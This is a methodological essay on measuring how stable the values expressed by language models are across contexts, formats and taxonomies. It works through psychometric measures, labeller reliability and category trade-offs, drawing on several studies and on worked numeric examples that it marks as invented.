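Psychologists measure the stability of values in two ways. Applied to models, rank-order stability asks whether several models keep their order on one value. Within-model stability, which psychologists call ipsative stability, asks whether one model keeps its own order of values. If x(m, v, c) is the strength of value v in model m's answers in context c, the two measures are

Rᵥ = correlation, across models, between x(m, v, 1) and x(m, v, 2)

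Iₘ = correlation, across values, between x(m, v, 1) and x(m, v, 2)

The table gives invented figures for three models. Each is the percentage of replies that express a value.

| Model | Career questions: benevolence | Career: security | Career: achievement | Medical questions: benevolence | Medical: security | Medical: achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 30 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
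| B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 50 | 10 |

Model A leads B and B leads C on every value in both contexts, so rank-order stability is perfect. But each model ranks achievement first and security last for career questions and does the reverse for medical ones, and the within-model rank correlation is −1. The models kept their order because the medical questions shifted all three equally, raising security by 40 points and lowering achievement by 30.

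The opposite can also happen. Suppose the medical questions instead made A terse and C talkative, so that they swapped career profiles while B stayed the same. Achievement would still score highest and security lowest in every model, so the within-model correlation would be 1. But C would now score highest on every value and A lowest, so rank-order stability would be −1.

A claim that one model is more cautious than another therefore requires rank-order stability, while a claim about one model's priorities requires within-model stability. A high within-model correlation is informative about an individual model only if different models' profiles correlate less. For example, all three models in the table have the same order of values on career questions, so comparing A with C gives the same perfect rank correlation as comparing A's own profiles before and after a rewording.

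### Which changes should matter

Rewording a question or reordering its options does not change its meaning, so any resulting change in the profile is error. A change of topic, however, can give a model good reason to express different values. For example, security is more relevant when a patient wants to stop taking a medicine than when a user wants a title for a poem. In the free answers that Chetvergov and colleagues collected, the leading value was benevolence in social situations, conformity in everyday dilemmas, and security in conflicts over AI. They treat this variation as part of the profile rather than as noise. Users' needs can also justify variation, since someone who is grieving and someone who asked for a blunt review should get different replies.

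Differences between languages are harder to classify. Claude's greater warmth in Hindi could suit local conventions of politeness, or it could mean that Hindi speakers get a less candid opinion of their business plans. Researchers describing the model in general have to count the difference as instability, while those describing its behavior in each language can treat it as a result.

Before attributing a change in answers to the prompt, a study should measure how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. *Do LLMs Have Values?* reports a test in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted the emoji in each tweet five times at a low randomness setting. More than half of the tweets got inconsistent answers, although both models were highly consistent on mathematics. Choosing an emoji isn't a value judgment, but answers to questions about values may vary just as much, because those questions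 also lack a single correct answer.

The labeller can add instability of its own. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) had several language models score 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value on a scale from −10 to 10. Scores for the same text varied a good deal between rating models and changed when the researchers paraphrased the prompt. Ranking texts against each other gave steadier results. A study of paraphrased questions should therefore keep its labelling instructions constant, or some of the labeller's inconsistency will look like inconsistency in the model being studied.

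### Characters, topics and long conversations

Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024), in *Stick to your Role!*, applied both psychological measures to language models. They tested 21 models from six families, all from 2023 or early 2024. Each model first held a short conversation with a copy of itself that played a human user. The opening message set the topic, which was grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. The researchers then inserted one item from a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire as the user's next message, testing each item separately so that no answer could influence another. None of the topics has much to do with values, so a stable model should answer similarly after all five. Stability is the average correlation over all pairs of topics.

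The model had no assigned character in some runs, and in others it played one of 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or one of 50 real-world personas. Rank-order stability in this study measures whether the characters played by a single model keep their order on a value, for example whether Gandalf remains more benevolent than another character after a chat about chess. It doesn't show whether different models keep their order.

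| What the model played | Measure | Highest stability (Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assigned character | Within-model | 0.84 | 0.59–0.66 |
| Fictional characters | Rank-order | 0.43 | 0.57–0.66 |
| Real-world personas | Rank-order | 0.50 | 0.57–0.66 |

The figures for people come from one study that followed 10-year-olds for two years and another that followed 20-year-olds for eight. Kovač and colleagues point out that this comparison favors the models, because growing up is a much bigger change than a new topic of conversation. A model that scores below people is therefore clearly unstable, but one that scores above them may still be less stable than a person taking the same test. Without a character to play, many models scored far below people, including Qwen-7B at 0.18 and the base version of LLaMA-2-70B at 0.17. Every model that its developers had tuned for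 chat or instructions was more stable than its base version.

The within-model figures also leave out variation caused by the order of the answer options. The researchers shuffled the options 50 times, but they calculated stability separately for each shuffle and then averaged the results. The 0.84 therefore measures how stable the profile is across topics, not across option orders.

When Mixtral played fictional characters in conversation, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while within-model stability stayed high. A further analysis confirmed that the characters were drifting toward a common profile. Each character's order of values stayed steady partly because the character was becoming more like the others, so a within-model figure needs a baseline.

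Kovač and colleagues also tested how stable the characters' behavior was. The highest rank-order stability across topics was 0.31 for how many coins characters gave a beggar, 0.16 for what they did with a lost bag, and 0.68 for how much time they scheduled for religious practice. Characters with higher benevolence scores on the questionnaire tended to give more coins, but the correlation was below 0.3 even in the most stable models. A stable questionnaire profile would therefore predict a character's behavior only weakly.

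### Whether different models keep their order

Later studies measured whether models keep their rank order, which matters more for comparing them. *GYROval* (2026) ranks models on two axes of cultural values. For eleven models tested in more than one language, the rankings in different languages had an average correlation of 0.79 on the sacred–secular axis and 0.90 on the other. According to the study, both correlations are lower than would be expected if the models' true order never changed, so some models do change places between languages, although the order is mostly preserved. Changing the role in which the model makes a decision disturbed the rankings most, and changing the temperature disturbed them least.

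These correlations also depend on which models a study includes. When the researchers restricted every comparison to the same eleven models, agreement fell, because many of them have similar scores and easily change places in the ranking. A comparison of the three Claude models that Anthropic studied would have the same problem, since they differ only slightly. Low rank-order stability can therefore result from similarity between models, even if each model's profile is steady.

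Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models on 11 traits in five deployment contexts. They report Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical. For k contexts, it converts into the average rank correlation between two contexts:

r̄ = (kW − 1) / (k − 1)

The average W of 0.66 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58, with a range from 0.20 for fear to 0.88 for surprise. These traits aren't values, so the figures are only a rough guide to how stable value rankings would be.

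The same study divides the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the context and their interaction. The interaction is the extent to which a context affects some models differently from others. It accounts for 19.8% of the variation and is the only part that can change the models' order. In the invented example, the medical questions affected all three models equally, so there was a large context effect and no interaction.

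### Situational pressure in 106 models

*Do LLMs Have Values?*, the largest study of context, tested 106 models on 242 items from the World Values Survey. Its 625 backgrounds vary economic pressure, social norms, risk to the community and social hierarchy. Most of these changes may rightly alter an answer. For example, people whose community is in danger have more reason to care about security.

The study models how far each value moves from its neutral score as the pressure p rises from 0 to 1:

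shift ≈ |χ|p − γp²

The coefficient χ is the value's sensitivity to light pressure, and γ describes how the effect levels off as pressure increases. For example, with a χ of 0.4 and a γ of 0.2, moderate pressure (0.5) moves the score by 0.15 and full pressure moves it by only 0.20.

Social norms and hierarchy had the widest effects. Social norms significantly changed eight of the ten values, and hierarchy changed six. Power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while universalism and benevolence hardly changed. A finding that a model favors benevolence may therefore carry over to new situations better than a finding about power. Having the models reason before answering reduced their overall sensitivity by about 12%, but raised their sensitivity to risk by 13%.

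The study doesn't directly compare these shifts with the differences between models. For the closed-source models, the average dispersion of a model's own profiles is 0.159, and the average distance from the human mean is 0.984. The ratio of about one to six can't be used to judge how much context matters relative to the choice of model, because the researchers calculated dispersion on a two-dimensional map that distorts distances, and the distances from the human mean in the original ten dimensions. Those distances also compare models with people, not with other models.

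The distances from the human mean set a minimum for some gaps between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the human mean and Hunyuan-7B is 0.410 from it, so the two must be at least 1.095 apart. A prompt written to make Qwen2.5-7B favor power raised its score on that value from 0.44 to 0.85, a shift of 0.41. If the scales are the same, deliberate prompting can produce a shift more than a third as large as the minimum gap between Gemini and Hunyuan, two very different models. This is little evidence of how much incidental changes of context shift values, because nobody designs those changes to push a value in one direction.

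For 11 of 21 representative models, the variance in a model's value profiles across situations was smaller than the variance among people in even the most uniform country.

Because every model in the study answered every item in every context, researchers could divide the variance in each value's scores into model, context and interaction, as Trhlik and colleagues did for their traits. If the model's share were large and the interaction small, the ranking of the 106 models in one context would predict their ranking in the others fairly well.

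### Ratings, choices and free answers

Most of the evidence so far comes from varying the prompt while keeping the type of answer constant. Chetvergov and colleagues instead kept the situations the same and varied the type of answer. The median within-model correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.50 between choices and free answers, and 0.43 between ratings and free answers. Individual configurations varied widely, with correlations between ratings and choices ranging from −0.38 to 0.95.

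The models also completed a standard Schwartz questionnaire. The table shows how seven of the ten values ranked in the average profile for each format, with 1 as the strongest. Each average covers 14 to 34 configurations, depending on how many gave usable answers.

| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
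| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Only power ranks near the bottom in every format. Conformity is next to last in the questionnaire but first in the ratings. The median correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and its free answers was 0.04, so the questionnaire barely predicts which values the labeller finds in the model's writing. The difference in format may not be the only reason, because the questionnaire describes imaginary people instead of using the situations behind the other three formats.

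Labelling explains some of the other differences. Profiles for ratings and choices use the same value labels on the same prepared responses, so any labelling mistake affects both profiles and tends to make them agree. Free answers are new text, which brings new labelling mistakes. Universalism probably ranks ninth in free answers because the main labeller, ValueLlama, tends to miss it. Replacing ValueLlama with a different classifier changed the order of values slightly more (a correlation of 0.39) than switching from ratings to free answers did (0.43). Because the labelling is this uncertain, the lower correlations for free answers can't show how much the models' priorities change with the format.

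Two of the study's tests avoid the problem because they don't use value labels. The first checks whether a model chooses the response it rated higher. In the ten configurations that passed all the checks, the model typically did so about 73% of the time, counting tied ratings as half. The second test pairs a model's own free answer with each prepared response. In all 17 eligible configurations, the model preferred its own answer by a wide margin. A model can therefore choose consistently even when its measured value profile changes. However, it might prefer its own answer more for the wording than for the values it expresses.

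Option order affected choices in all 18 configurations that had enough data to test. Ten leaned toward the first option and eight toward the second, and the share of first options chosen ranged from 39% to 66%. If a model has no preference between security and self-direction but picks the first option 66% of the time, it will appear to prefer security in a test that always lists the security option first. Chetvergov and colleagues showed every pair in both orders, which largely removes this error, and treated a choice as stable only if it stayed the same in both.

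### Why no model met the standard for one shared profile

Chetvergov and colleagues set strict conditions for saying that a model has the same value profile in two formats. They measured how similar the two profiles were for the same situation and subtracted the similarity expected for random pairs of situations in the same collection. The result had to be positive and statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. It also had to have the same sign in at least three of the four collections and stay positive when any one collection was left out. Each collection needed at least 80 situations and at least 80% usable data.

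None of the 35 configurations met the last condition, because the main labeller assigned no value to too many free answers and left too many gaps in the comparison of ratings with choices. The data still suggest a weak connection between the profiles, though the study couldn't confirm it. For ratings and free answers, the estimated similarity was above the random baseline in all 18 configurations where it could be calculated, but the median difference was only 0.07.

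The other four labelling methods found a value in nearly every answer and might have met the condition. But the researchers had chosen their main method in advance, which kept them from picking whichever one gave the result they wanted.

### How this fits with the five-factor result

Ye and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.87 between a model's profiles from two sets of prompts, while Chetvergov and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between ratings and free answers. These results don't conflict, because Ye and colleagues changed only the prompts, keeping the format, labeller and categories the same, while Chetvergov and colleagues changed what the model had to do with the same situations. A model could give similar kinds of advice on many subjects and still use different priorities when it rates advice written by someone else.

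The five-factor measurement has other advantages. Each factor combines several specific values, so some of their random error cancels out. If the labeller consistently overstates a factor, it will do so for both sets of prompts, which raises the correlation.

The 0.87 may also reflect what the models have in common. Developers train most chat models to be considerate and careful, so nearly all of them might score high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, which would make any two models' profiles similar. If one model's profile from the first set of prompts correlated at 0.80 with another model's profile from the second set, most of the 0.87 would come from that shared pattern. Without this comparison between models, the result is better evidence of how models in general answer than of a stable profile specific to each model.

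### Whether some taxonomies are more stable than others

None of the studies discussed here compares the stability of two taxonomies on the same responses. Kovač and colleagues, Chetvergov and colleagues and *Do LLMs Have Values?* all use Schwartz's ten values. Ye and colleagues compare their factors with Schwartz's values in three tests, but none of these measures stability. The evidence on stability is therefore more about models and formats than about taxonomies. The 0.87 for the five factors is not a reason to prefer them to Schwartz's values, because nobody has measured Schwartz's values in the same answers to the two sets of prompts.

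This comparison would need little new data. Researchers could send a set of requests and their paraphrases to a dozen models, label all the answers once with each taxonomy, and calculate both kinds of stability. Since the paraphrases have the same meaning, the taxonomy whose profiles changed less would be more stable, as long as several labellers gave the same result.

The taxonomies should also have similar numbers of categories, because broad categories gain stability from averaging. Suppose a category averages k specific values that share the same stable differences between models, and each value also has independent random error of equal variance. The category's correlation across paraphrases is then

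r = k / (k + 1)

This gives 0.50 for a single value and 0.91 for a category of ten, even though the values in the category are individually no more stable. Schwartz's four broader groups could fairly be compared with the five top-level categories of *Values in the Wild*, but not with its 3,307 individual values.

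## How the criteria conflict and how purpose decides between them

Improving a taxonomy on one criterion often makes it worse on another. Merging categories is the simplest case. For example, two labellers might each sort the same 100 responses into honesty, transparency, warmth and encouragement, with one label per response, and each use every label 25 times.

| | Second: honesty | Second: transparency | Second: warmth | Second: encouragement |
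|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: honesty | 15 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| First: transparency | 8 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| First: warmth | 1 | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| First: encouragement | 1 | 1 | 8 | 15 |

They agree on 60 responses. On 32 they split between honesty and transparency or between warmth and encouragement, and on the remaining 8 one picks a label from the first pair and the other picks one from the second. Chance alone would give 25% agreement, so kappa, which corrects for chance, is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.47. A researcher who merges honesty with transparency ("frankness") and warmth with encouragement ("kindness") turns the 32 disagreements within pairs into agreements. Agreement rises to 92%, chance agreement to 50%, and kappa to 0.84.

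The gain comes from merging the labels that the labellers confuse. Merging honesty with warmth and transparency with encouragement would also leave two categories, but agreement would rise only to 64% and kappa would fall to 0.28.

### Detail against reliability

Suppose model A expresses honesty in 40% of its responses and transparency in 10%, while model B does the reverse. Both express warmth in 25% and encouragement in 25%. Under the merged scheme, both models express frankness in 50% of their responses and kindness in 50%, so no number of labelled responses would distinguish them.

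The difference still shows with the four original labels, although labelling errors shrink it. If the first labeller is always right and the second makes the errors in the table, the second will find honesty in 29.2% of A's responses and 20.8% of B's, so the true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 8.4. The expected gap would pass the usual 5% significance threshold with about 14 responses per model if the labels were perfect, but it would take about 200 with the second labeller's labels.

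More data can make up for random labelling errors, but it can't restore a distinction that merging labels has removed. This is a reason to keep fine labels even when kappa is mediocre, provided the errors are random.

### Few categories against coverage

Merging honesty and frankness doesn't reduce coverage, because any response that fits honesty also fits frankness, but dropping or omitting a category does. Suppose the eight responses for which the labellers chose labels from different pairs all express thoroughness, which has no label. The labellers had to give them labels that didn't fit, so coverage is 92%.

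A fifth label for thoroughness would raise coverage to 100%. If both labellers then used it for those eight responses, agreement would rise to 68% and kappa to 0.59. So a longer list can be more reliable than a shorter one when the disagreement came from a missing category. But each new label also creates new boundaries, such as the one between thoroughness and accuracy, and later labels usually cover fewer responses than earlier ones.

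### Sensitivity to context against stability

A single model's profile can also change between settings. Suppose model A expresses honesty in 40% of its replies to medical questions and transparency in 10%, and the reverse in its product reviews. The correlation between its two four-label profiles is −1, the lowest possible within-model stability. With the merged labels, both profiles are 50% frankness and 50% kindness, so the model looks perfectly stable.

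A change in a value between topics may suit what users need or may be noise, and paraphrasing the requests helps to tell which. If honesty moves by 30 points between topics but only 3 between paraphrases, the labels are sensitive to context without being unstable. If it moves by 30 points in both cases, the labeller may be choosing between two near-synonyms based on the request's wording, and merging them would lose little.

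### Bandwidth and fidelity in psychological testing

Psychologists faced the conflict between detail and reliability long before language models existed. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser discussed it in *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions* (1957), using two terms from information theory. Bandwidth is the range of things a test measures, and fidelity is how precisely it measures each one.

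A tester with time for 40 questions can ask them all about one trait or ask ten about each of four. If any two questions about the same trait correlate at 0.1, Cronbach's alpha is 0.82 for the 40-question scale and 0.53 for each ten-question scale. Value labelling involves a similar trade-off. If a study labels 1,000 responses with one value each, four equally common categories have 250 examples each, while 100 categories have ten each. The typical sampling error is about 5% of a category's share with four categories and 31% with 100.

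Later researchers disagreed on a related question, whether broad or narrow traits predict better. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-fidelity dilemma in personality measurement for personnel selection*, reviewed evidence on hiring and favored broad traits, such as the Big Five, for predicting job performance. They attributed the supposed advantages of narrow traits mainly to statistical artifacts. A reply, *Narrow reasoning about the use of broad personality measures for personnel selection*, argues that several measures of single traits predict and explain performance better than an aggregate of them, and cites Ones and Viswesvaran's own data in support.

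Whether two values predict an outcome better merged or separate depends on how each correlates with that outcome. Suppose that honesty and transparency scores correlate at 0.5 across models, and a researcher wants to predict how rarely a model misleads its users. If each score correlates at 0.30 with that outcome, their sum correlates at 0.35 and predicts better than either one alone. If honesty correlates at 0.40 and transparency not at all, the sum correlates at only 0.23 and predicts worse than honesty alone.

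On the data used to choose the weights, giving each score its own best-fitting weight predicts at least as well as adding the two scores together. It can do worse on new data, because weights estimated from small samples are unreliable. Personnel researchers can test thousands of applicants, but a study of AI models may have only a few dozen models. This favors broad categories for prediction, unless there is a good reason in advance to single out a narrow one.

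### Detecting the 19 Schwartz values in text

Recent work on detecting Schwartz's values shows how much harder fine categories are to apply. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) trained classifiers on 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, which people had labelled with the 19 values. People rather than language models wrote most of these texts, and software translated about 86% of the sentences into English. The results therefore show how well labellers can apply the categories, but are only indirect evidence of how well the categories fit AI responses.

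The main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) with recall (the share of correct labels that the classifier finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 was about 0.73 for detecting whether a sentence expresses any value at all, while the best average across the 19 separate values was 0.332. The gap overstates how much harder the second task is, because a high F1 is easier to reach for common categories. About 51% of the test sentences express some value, so a classifier that always answered yes would score 0.67 on the first task. It would average about 0.06 across the 19 values.

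Common values were also easier to detect, on average, than rare ones. Six values that each occur in more than 4% of sentences averaged 0.402, and eight that occur in less than 2% averaged 0.238. But the two most easily detected values, concern for nature (0.578) and tradition (0.466), occur in only 2.0% and 1.4% of sentences. Yeste and Rosso attribute this to distinctive vocabulary, such as "climate" and "heritage". Self-direction in action is more common, at 3.5%, but scored only 0.218 because writers express it in many ways. Rarity alone is therefore a poor reason to merge a category. Merging nature into universalism, for example, would remove the value that the classifier detects best.

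To test whether broader groups are easier to detect, Yeste and Rosso (2026, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*) combined the 19 values into eight overlapping groups, arranged in opposed pairs. A sentence belongs to a group if it expresses any of the group's values. The table gives the best results on the test sentences.

| Opposed groups | Average F1 | First group | Second group |
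|---|---|---|---|
| Growth vs. self-protection | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Social focus vs. personal focus | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Self-transcendence vs. self-enhancement | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Openness to change vs. conservation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.50 |

All four averages are higher than 0.332, but part of the gain again comes from how common the groups are. Openness occurs in about 8% of sentences and conservation in about 20%, so always answering yes would score 0.15 and 0.33. The classifier beats those baselines by 0.19 and 0.17. Measured this way, openness is no harder to detect than conservation, although its raw score is much lower. The scores come from single training runs, and Yeste and Rosso warn against relying on differences of one or two points.

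The decision threshold also affects how well a fine scheme scores. By default, a classifier assigns a label when its estimated probability exceeds 0.5, but estimates for rare values are seldom that high. In the 19-value study, lowering the threshold to about 0.3 raised the average F1 from 0.282 to 0.315 without changing the categories. Comparing a fine scheme with a coarse one at the default threshold would therefore understate how well the fine one can perform.

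Merging neighbors on Schwartz's circle would probably help less here than merging the pairs does in the four-label example, where 32 of the 40 disagreements were within pairs. Errors fell between neighbors only modestly more often than chance would predict. After adjusting for how often each value was involved in errors, the correlation between confusion and distance on the circle was −0.18.

These classifiers learned from labelled examples, whereas studies of AI values more often prompt a general language model. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, by the same two researchers, compared the two approaches on the same collection. Prompted models with 12 to 123 billion parameters averaged at most 0.241 over the 19 values, while a much smaller trained classifier averaged 0.314. The largest prompted model dates from July 2024, so current models may do better, particularly with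 examples in the prompt.

### Reporting several levels of a hierarchy

Researchers can avoid choosing between four labels and two by reporting both. In the four-label example, they would publish a kappa of 0.47 for the fine labels and 0.84 for the merged ones, and show A's and B's profiles at each level. A reader would then see that the models are equally frank, and that their difference depends on a distinction the labellers often missed.

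This only works if the upper levels group together the labels that people confuse. Huang and colleagues grouped labels by meaning, which doesn't guarantee this, and disagreements between labels in different upper categories remain after merging. Having several levels also gives researchers several chances to find a difference, so they should choose the main level before seeing the results.

Labellers should assign the fine labels first and combine them into broad groups afterwards. Yeste and Rosso tested the reverse order, in which a classifier first identifies the broad group and then considers only the values inside it. This did not reliably improve detection and made it significantly worse for some groups, because the classifier misses a value whenever the first step misses its group. For example, if the first step catches 80% of the sentences that express security and the second step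 alone would catch 60%, the two together catch 48% when their errors are independent.

The same study shows how such a procedure can look better than it is. A filter that removed sentences without any apparent value raised the score for growth and self-protection from 0.58 to 0.77, but only on the sentences that passed the filter. On the full test set, including the sentences the filter had wrongly removed, the score was still 0.58.

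### Allowing several labels

Some of the 32 confusions may come from responses that express both values. A model that admits a mistake and explains how it happened is arguably both honest and transparent, but labellers can mark only one value. Suppose half of the confused responses are like this, and both labellers mark both values once the instructions allow it. If nothing else changes, kappa for honesty rises from 0.47 to 0.71 without merging the two values.

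Allowing several labels per text helps more when the texts are longer. Only about 6% of the news and manifesto sentences carry more than one value, whereas the model used in *Values in the Wild* extracted an average of four per conversation. But labellers can then also differ in how many labels they assign, so they need rules for when a value is strong enough to count.

Better instructions can also reduce confusion without merging categories. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* started with prompts that defined every value, then added two short passages of definitions or labelling advice chosen to suit each sentence. This raised F1 by about 0.02 for Gemma, the smallest of the prompted models, while two random passages hardly helped. The gain was small, but it was significant for all three prompted models.

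### Keeping formats apart

When a model's ratings, choices and free answers give different profiles, a separate profile for each format is more informative than an average. If a model shows 40% honesty and 10% transparency in free answers but the reverse in its choices, the average is 25% for each, which matches neither format.

Separate profiles need more data, which raises the bandwidth problem again. Splitting a fixed number of responses evenly among three formats makes the standard error of each profile about 1.7 times as large. Separate profiles also don't solve the labelling problems specific to free answers. A study with a limited budget might do better to measure only the format relevant to its question. For a study of advice to users, that is the free answer.

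### Comparing models with people

Someone who wants to compare a model's priorities with those of people needs categories that already have human data. Schwartz's values have much more of this data than any scheme built from model outputs, and they also have published definitions and predictions about which values should conflict. If an automatic classifier assigns the labels, the ten values or the four broader groups are safer than the full set of 19.

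The main difficulty is that most human data come from questionnaires in which people describe themselves. Models can answer the same questionnaires, but their answers are weak evidence about the advice they write. A fair comparison would require people and models to answer the same requests for advice, and the same labellers to label both sets of answers without knowing whether a person or a model wrote each one.

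Even then, the comparison would miss values such as thoroughness and accuracy, which Schwartz's list barely covers.

### Discovery and monitoring

A list derived from model outputs suits discovery because it can include values that nobody thought to look for. It also suits monitoring rare behavior because it can keep specific labels, such as "amorality," that a broad category would hide. Discovery requires extracting values again from new conversations, but monitoring requires a fixed list so that a change in frequency reflects the model rather than a change in the labels.

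Rare labels are also the most vulnerable to false alarms. If a value appears in 30 of 300,000 conversations (0.01%), a labeller that finds all 30 but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will add about 300 false cases, so only about one flag in eleven will be correct. For now, a flag is a reason for a person to look at the conversation, where privacy rules allow it, and the raw count of flags is a poor estimate of how often the behavior occurs.

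### Tracking releases

A developer comparing each new model with the last one needs a few measures whose meaning stays the same across models. Anthropic's four axes serve this purpose better than its 339 underlying values. If nothing had changed between two models, separate tests of 339 values at the 5% level would still produce about 17 false differences on average, while four tests would produce 0.2. Stricter thresholds would reduce the number of false differences, but they would also miss small changes that an axis can detect by combining many values.

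The next release may change in a direction that the axes don't measure. If model B replaced model A, an axis running from frankness to kindness would show no change, even though honesty had fallen from 40% to 10%. This could easily happen because the existing axes miss most of the variation between conversations. Recalculating them for every release would pick up new directions but prevent comparison with older models. It is better to keep the axes fixed and check separately whether any of the underlying labels has moved by a large amount. The labelling model must also stay fixed.

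### Predicting safety

For predicting safety, the best scheme is the one whose scores predict the behavior of models not used to build or fit it. The scheme's theory and origin don't matter much. Ye and colleagues' five factors have the best published result of the schemes compared here, but their lead over Schwartz's four groups is modest.

The small number of models is a serious limitation. In ordinary linear regression, p predictors with no real relation to the outcome still explain an average share of its variation equal to

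p / (n − 1)

in a sample of n models. With the 17 models for which Ye and colleagues list safety scores, ten useless predictors would appear to explain 62.5% of the variation, and four would appear to explain 25%. The test therefore has to use new models, preferably from developers whose models were not in the original sample.

If a safety benchmark is cheap to run, researchers should run it rather than predict its score from a model's values. Value profiles could be useful where the harm is rare, expensive to test for or visible only after months of use. But researchers have the fewest examples of those harms, so a scheme that predicts benchmark scores well may have no record of predicting the harms that would justify using it.
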